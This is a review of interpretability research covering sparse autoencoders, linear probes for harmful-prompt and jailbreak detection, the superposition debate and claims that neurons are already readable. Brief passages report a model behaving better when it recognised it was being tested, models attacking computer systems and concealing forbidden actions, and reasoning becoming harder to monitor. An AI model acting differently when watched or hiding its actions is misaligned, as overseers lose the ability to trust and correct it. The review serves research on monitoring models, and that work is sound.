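They suspect that the problem is the choice of units and that the same model might look much simpler in terms of others. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable without an autoencoder. If so, the better units might even be the neurons themselves. Other researchers have gone back to changing how models train. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues, who force most of a model's weights to be zero. This makes circuits easier to read but the model less capable, and Drori has since found that the readable circuits can misrepresent what the model does.

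### Are the features useful?

By 2025, some researchers were asking whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this and published their results that March. They used about 4,000 prompts to train detectors to identify harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model. They then tested the detectors on other prompts, including unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals.

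The rival method was a linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. Detectors that used five or more autoencoder features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred worse, and no single feature matched the probe. The team had expected the probe to win on familiar prompts, but a detector built from a few features to do better on unfamiliar ones, because it would have less chance to fit accidental patterns.

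Autoencoders did help in one respect, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as ending in brackets. The team then cleaned up the data. Even here, simpler methods might have been enough. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with ordinary methods across many such detection tasks and found that adding autoencoders to the available methods gave no consistent improvement. They also got similar results without autoencoders when looking for accidental patterns in data.

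Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that these experiments test the wrong thing. Even an autoencoder that split the activations into exactly the right concepts might not produce better detectors than a linear probe. One bad result on detection does seem to be weak evidence about whether the features are real, but Smith and colleagues were relying on more than one result. Other groups had reported disappointing results when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and the successes were mostly in rather contrived settings. The team argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be this hard to find a task where they beat other methods.

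In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, which Marks's reply also doesn't cover. They generated synthetic data with known features, much as Sharkey and colleagues had done, and counted how many features each autoencoder recovered. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them, while explaining about 71% of the variance. So a good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions. On activations from real language models, autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests. High scores on those tests therefore don't show that the trained features are meaningful, though the features may still be meaningful.

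The remaining defence of autoencoders is more modest. Marks thinks of them as a fancy way to cluster activations, and argues that they are most valuable where nobody has the labelled data that a probe needs. For example, one classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on their gender. Researchers can remove this bias by looking through the classifier's features and switching off the ones about gender, without needing any examples that separate gender from profession. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, so it was easier than it had seemed. Marks also grants that people who had hoped for enumerative safety "probably do have a big update to make".

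### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's team scaled back its basic research on autoencoders after the March results, and in December 2025 it gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers instead pick a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and use the simplest method that works. They wrote that they had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and learned little in the first six months, because they were measuring reconstruction and sparsity and did not know what level of error would be good enough.

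Nanda and colleagues' main example came from Anthropic. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to misbehave 0% of the time, but it was also good at noticing when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness, its rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. The team had found the direction with a simple technique, and autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. They also accept that some researchers should keep pursuing more ambitious goals, and say their own team disagrees about how many.

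Anthropic kept the original aim for longer. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still included new work in June on autoencoders that average over whole turns of a conversation. But on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes how models think at other levels of detail.

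Lindsey gives several reasons, most of them about how AI has changed. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more urgent to monitor activations. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Training meant to improve a model's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and the team wants to understand why. Investigators can make progress on any of these problems with a partial view of the model, whereas the safety argument of 2022 needed a complete one.

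## Does superposition explain what is seen in real networks?

Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to use superposition, but were much less sure that the toy models' geometric shapes and sudden changes during training would appear there too. Four years later, the main dispute is about neurons.

People often conflate the claim that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions with the claim that this is why single neurons respond to unrelated things. The first can be true even if the second is false. Most of the evidence for superposition supports only the first claim, and the critics of autumn 2026 mostly attacked the second.

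### Mixed neurons without superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features. When only A is active, the neurons output 0.8 and 0.6. When only B is active, they output −0.6 and 0.8. Both neurons respond to both features, so each looks polysemantic. But 0.8 times the first output plus 0.6 times the second is 1 when A is active and 0 when it isn't, whether or not B is active. The features are rotated away from the neurons but do not interfere with each other.

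Plain ReLU neurons can't do exactly this, because they never output negative numbers. But most current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers and can output positive or negative numbers.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought that most networks represent features as directions, but that only some networks align those directions with neurons or keep them from overlapping. Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron makes alignment with neurons more likely but does not guarantee it.

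Rotation also seems to matter in practice. According to *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, principal components explain the image classifier AlexNet better than its neurons do. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. They are at right angles to each other, so there are never more of them than dimensions, and changing the axes helped without adding any directions. AlexNet might also use superposition, but its neurons can be a poor choice of unit even if it doesn't.

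*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives two other possible explanations for polysemantic neurons. The network may represent features nonlinearly, or it may build representations by composition, with no separate features at all. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, also distinguished composition from superposition. For example, a network could represent a red car with one neuron for red and another for cars. The red neuron would also respond to apples and post boxes because they are red, which does not require superposition.

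### The evidence for superposition

Superposition assumes that features are directions, and a network trained on the board game Othello once looked like a counterexample. Li, Hopkins and colleagues, including Wattenberg, had trained it to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. When they tried to read the state of the board from its activations, a small nonlinear network got 1.7% of squares wrong at best, but linear probes got more than 20% wrong. Olah predicted that the network represented the board linearly after all, and Neel Nanda confirmed this in 2023. The earlier probes had looked for black and white discs, but the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, which linear probes can read well.

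This was a good test because the prediction could easily have failed, but it tested only the assumption about directions. A board of 64 squares, each in one of three states, needs at most 192 directions. The network had 512 dimensions, so it could represent the whole board without superposition.

Work on scaling laws bears more directly on the number of features. A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of the model's size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore explain this with a version of the toy model. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 in m dimensions add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/m. If a model of width m stores every feature and its errors come from interference, its loss should therefore fall as 1/m, halving when the width doubles, almost regardless of how common each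 feature is.

Without superposition, the model would store the m most common features and drop the rest. If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, then the total frequency of the dropped features and the loss both fall as m^(−(α−1)). The exponent therefore depends on the data.

Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and tested the prediction on several families of open language models. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as about m^(−0.91), close to the predicted m^(−1). Without superposition, α would have to be about 1.9 to give the same exponent, but word frequencies in ordinary text have an α near 1, so extra width would barely reduce the loss. This favours superposition, though wider models usually have more of everything else too, so width may not account for all of the drop in loss.

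Adversarial examples are another test. In the 2022 toy model, vulnerability to small malicious changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed. An attacker can change many features by tiny amounts, and if their arrows all overlap slightly with a target feature's arrow, the changes add up in the target's reading. Without overlaps, the attacker would have to change the target feature itself.

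Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changes how robust the model is to adversarial attacks, and training the model to resist attacks reduces superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only the effect of training against attacks, which again reduced superposition. They had to estimate this indirectly, since nobody has a list of ResNet18's features. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable, and that the arrangement of the features predicts which attacks work. They found similar patterns in a vision transformer trained on small photographs. So superposition is a plausible cause of adversarial examples, but neither study shows that it is the main cause in large networks.

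None of these tests looks at whether individual neurons are readable.

### The claim that neurons are already clean

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 work on InceptionV1 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes in a long essay that the field misread its best-known examples of superposition and that most neurons are readable as they are. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) dates the essay's publication to 15 October 2026.

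One of these examples is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. The 2020 paper ruled out a shared visual cue, but Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

The other example is the car feature that seemed to disappear into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found that circuit in 2019 and took it to mean that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. If so, there is no sign that the network was storing a car. Cammarata also knows of no second published circuit of this kind. That is surprising for such an influential idea, although it may be partly because so many researchers stopped studying neurons and moved to autoencoders.

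The best evidence in the essay is an experiment on InceptionV1, a network in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and now describes 99–100% of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable. If the neurons had been mixing features because the network had too few neurons, retraining it at the same size shouldn't have made them easy to interpret.

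The last layer of an image classifier may be an easy case, though. InceptionV1's has 1,024 neurons, and the network sorts pictures into about 1,000 categories, so that layer might not need superposition. Cammarata partly answers this by training versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, all of which were broadly readable. Neurons in the smaller versions stand for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. This is partly consistent with the 2022 paper, whose toy model also merges features that tend to occur together when space runs out, keeping only what they share.

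Language models matter more for the dispute because their neurons used to look much harder to interpret. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A 2023 project at OpenAI, which Cammarata started, counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, found instead that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%.

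A gated neuron can output positive or negative numbers, and each sign, or pole, can have its own function, so the audit counts the two poles separately. That is reasonable for describing what the neuron does. But a neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two clean poles, while Elhage and colleagues would call it polysemantic. It would also store two features as opposites in one dimension, which is the simplest form of superposition in the toy model. So even if every pole had a single function, a layer could still hold up to twice as many features as it has neurons.

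Cammarata says the 90% also depends on what counts as one job and how far into the weaker activations one looks. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata would rather treat the number as a rough indication than as a score.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative explanation for most of the remaining mixed neurons is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing and then, as training continues, related things as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings.

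Recursive generalization differs from superposition in what it predicts about a neuron's meanings. Under superposition, features can share a neuron simply because they rarely occur together, so knowing one tells you little about the other. Recursive generalization predicts a path between them. The danger is that a determined reader can find a path between almost any two ideas. IBTimes UK reports a similar objection from Nanda, who thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

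Watching a neuron during training is a good answer to this worry, because it shows whether the intermediate steps appear in the right order. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and reports that they came to respond to features closely related to those they already detected. A few selected training histories are still weak evidence about all the neurons in a large language model. Correctly predicting what a neuron will respond to next would be more convincing.

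### Measuring what neurons do

In November, Goodfire published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It stud ​ies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of these groups. Cammarata is a co-author, as is Thomas McGrath, who had corrected part of the 2022 paper's theory.

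Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass through the model. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons' influence comes from their strongest activations. The team then traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, and grouped these uses into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron with one mode can still respond to several topics, because texts on different subjects can fall into the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in each. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

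They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether it could predict the neuron's behaviour. A second model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since random text is seldom close to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions therefore capture most of what the neurons do when they fire strongly, but leave out a good deal.

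Goodfire sells interpretability work, and the essay attracted commercial attention. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Given these commercial interests, it helps that two researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion with a different method.

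In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron in a transformer adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the numbers that the model passes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

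One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but not if judged by its output, which only adds "John". The 1% therefore can't be compared directly with older figures based on what makes neurons fire.

Shone and Dunlap's finding does count against one explanation of polysemantic neurons. In Bricken and colleagues' single-neuron example, the neuron fires for two features with different next tokens, so the model has to split its prediction between them. Such a neuron would promote both tokens every time it fired. Shone and Dunlap looked for this sort of mixture and rarely found it.

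*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also tested whether neurons are useful. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### The replies

Several researchers think that Cammarata's essay changes little. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford said that it amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda called the work interesting but said that it doesn't significantly change the big picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far, and says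 that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

That question is hard to avoid when so many neurons are active at once. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models, keeping only as many of the strongest activations as needed to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more of them in total:

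| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect description, nobody could read all the descriptions to find out why the model chose one token. People would need a shorter account of which neurons matter for a particular question. Such an account may be possible, since inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and accurate.

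Goodfire's own figure also looks less impressive when more neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left alone one expert that is always switched on. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%. None of this tests whether 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to check next.

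testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results rest on. People wanted interpretability partly to anticipate how models behave in situations that nobody has tested, and a description that works on ordinary text might fail on gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This seems like the most useful objection for safety purposes, and Goodfire could test it with the descriptions it already has.

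### Readable neurons can still share dimensions

If Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has one function, there would be few mixed neurons for superposition to explain. But other parts of the model could still hold more features than they have dimensions.

The most likely place for superposition is the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Each layer reads from it and adds its results. The stream has dimensions but no neurons, since no nonlinear function is applied to its numbers individually. In Llama-3.1-8B it is 4,096 numbers wide, while each layer has 14,336 neurons that write to it. If most of the neurons in even one layer have different meanings, the vectors they write can't all be at right angles, and the stream has to hold more features than it has dimensions. The 32 layers together have 458,752 neurons. Many probably repeat each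 other, and later layers may erase some of what earlier ones wrote. But Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers do seem to share the stream's dimensions. Readable neurons therefore look like evidence for superposition in the stream.

*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes nearly this position. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is close to full capacity, but not among its neurons. Linsefors's reasons are that compression is more necessary in the stream and that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise.

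Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. One overlap hardly matters, but if 4,096 neurons with unrelated vectors are equally active, their overlaps add up to noise of about √4,096/64 = 1, as much as the full signal from one neuron. Real neurons are not equally active and their vectors are not random, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, a network with this noise in its stream and similar noise among its neurons would have to use a lot of its capacity to correct errors, which Linsefors thinks is probably not worth it. Linsefors also points out that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components finds fewer live components than there are neurons.

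This would save researchers from having to train an autoencoder to find out what neurons mean, but it would not give them clean circuits. Like the features in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the neurons would still have to pass information through the narrow stream, so some of the connections between them would be interference weights.
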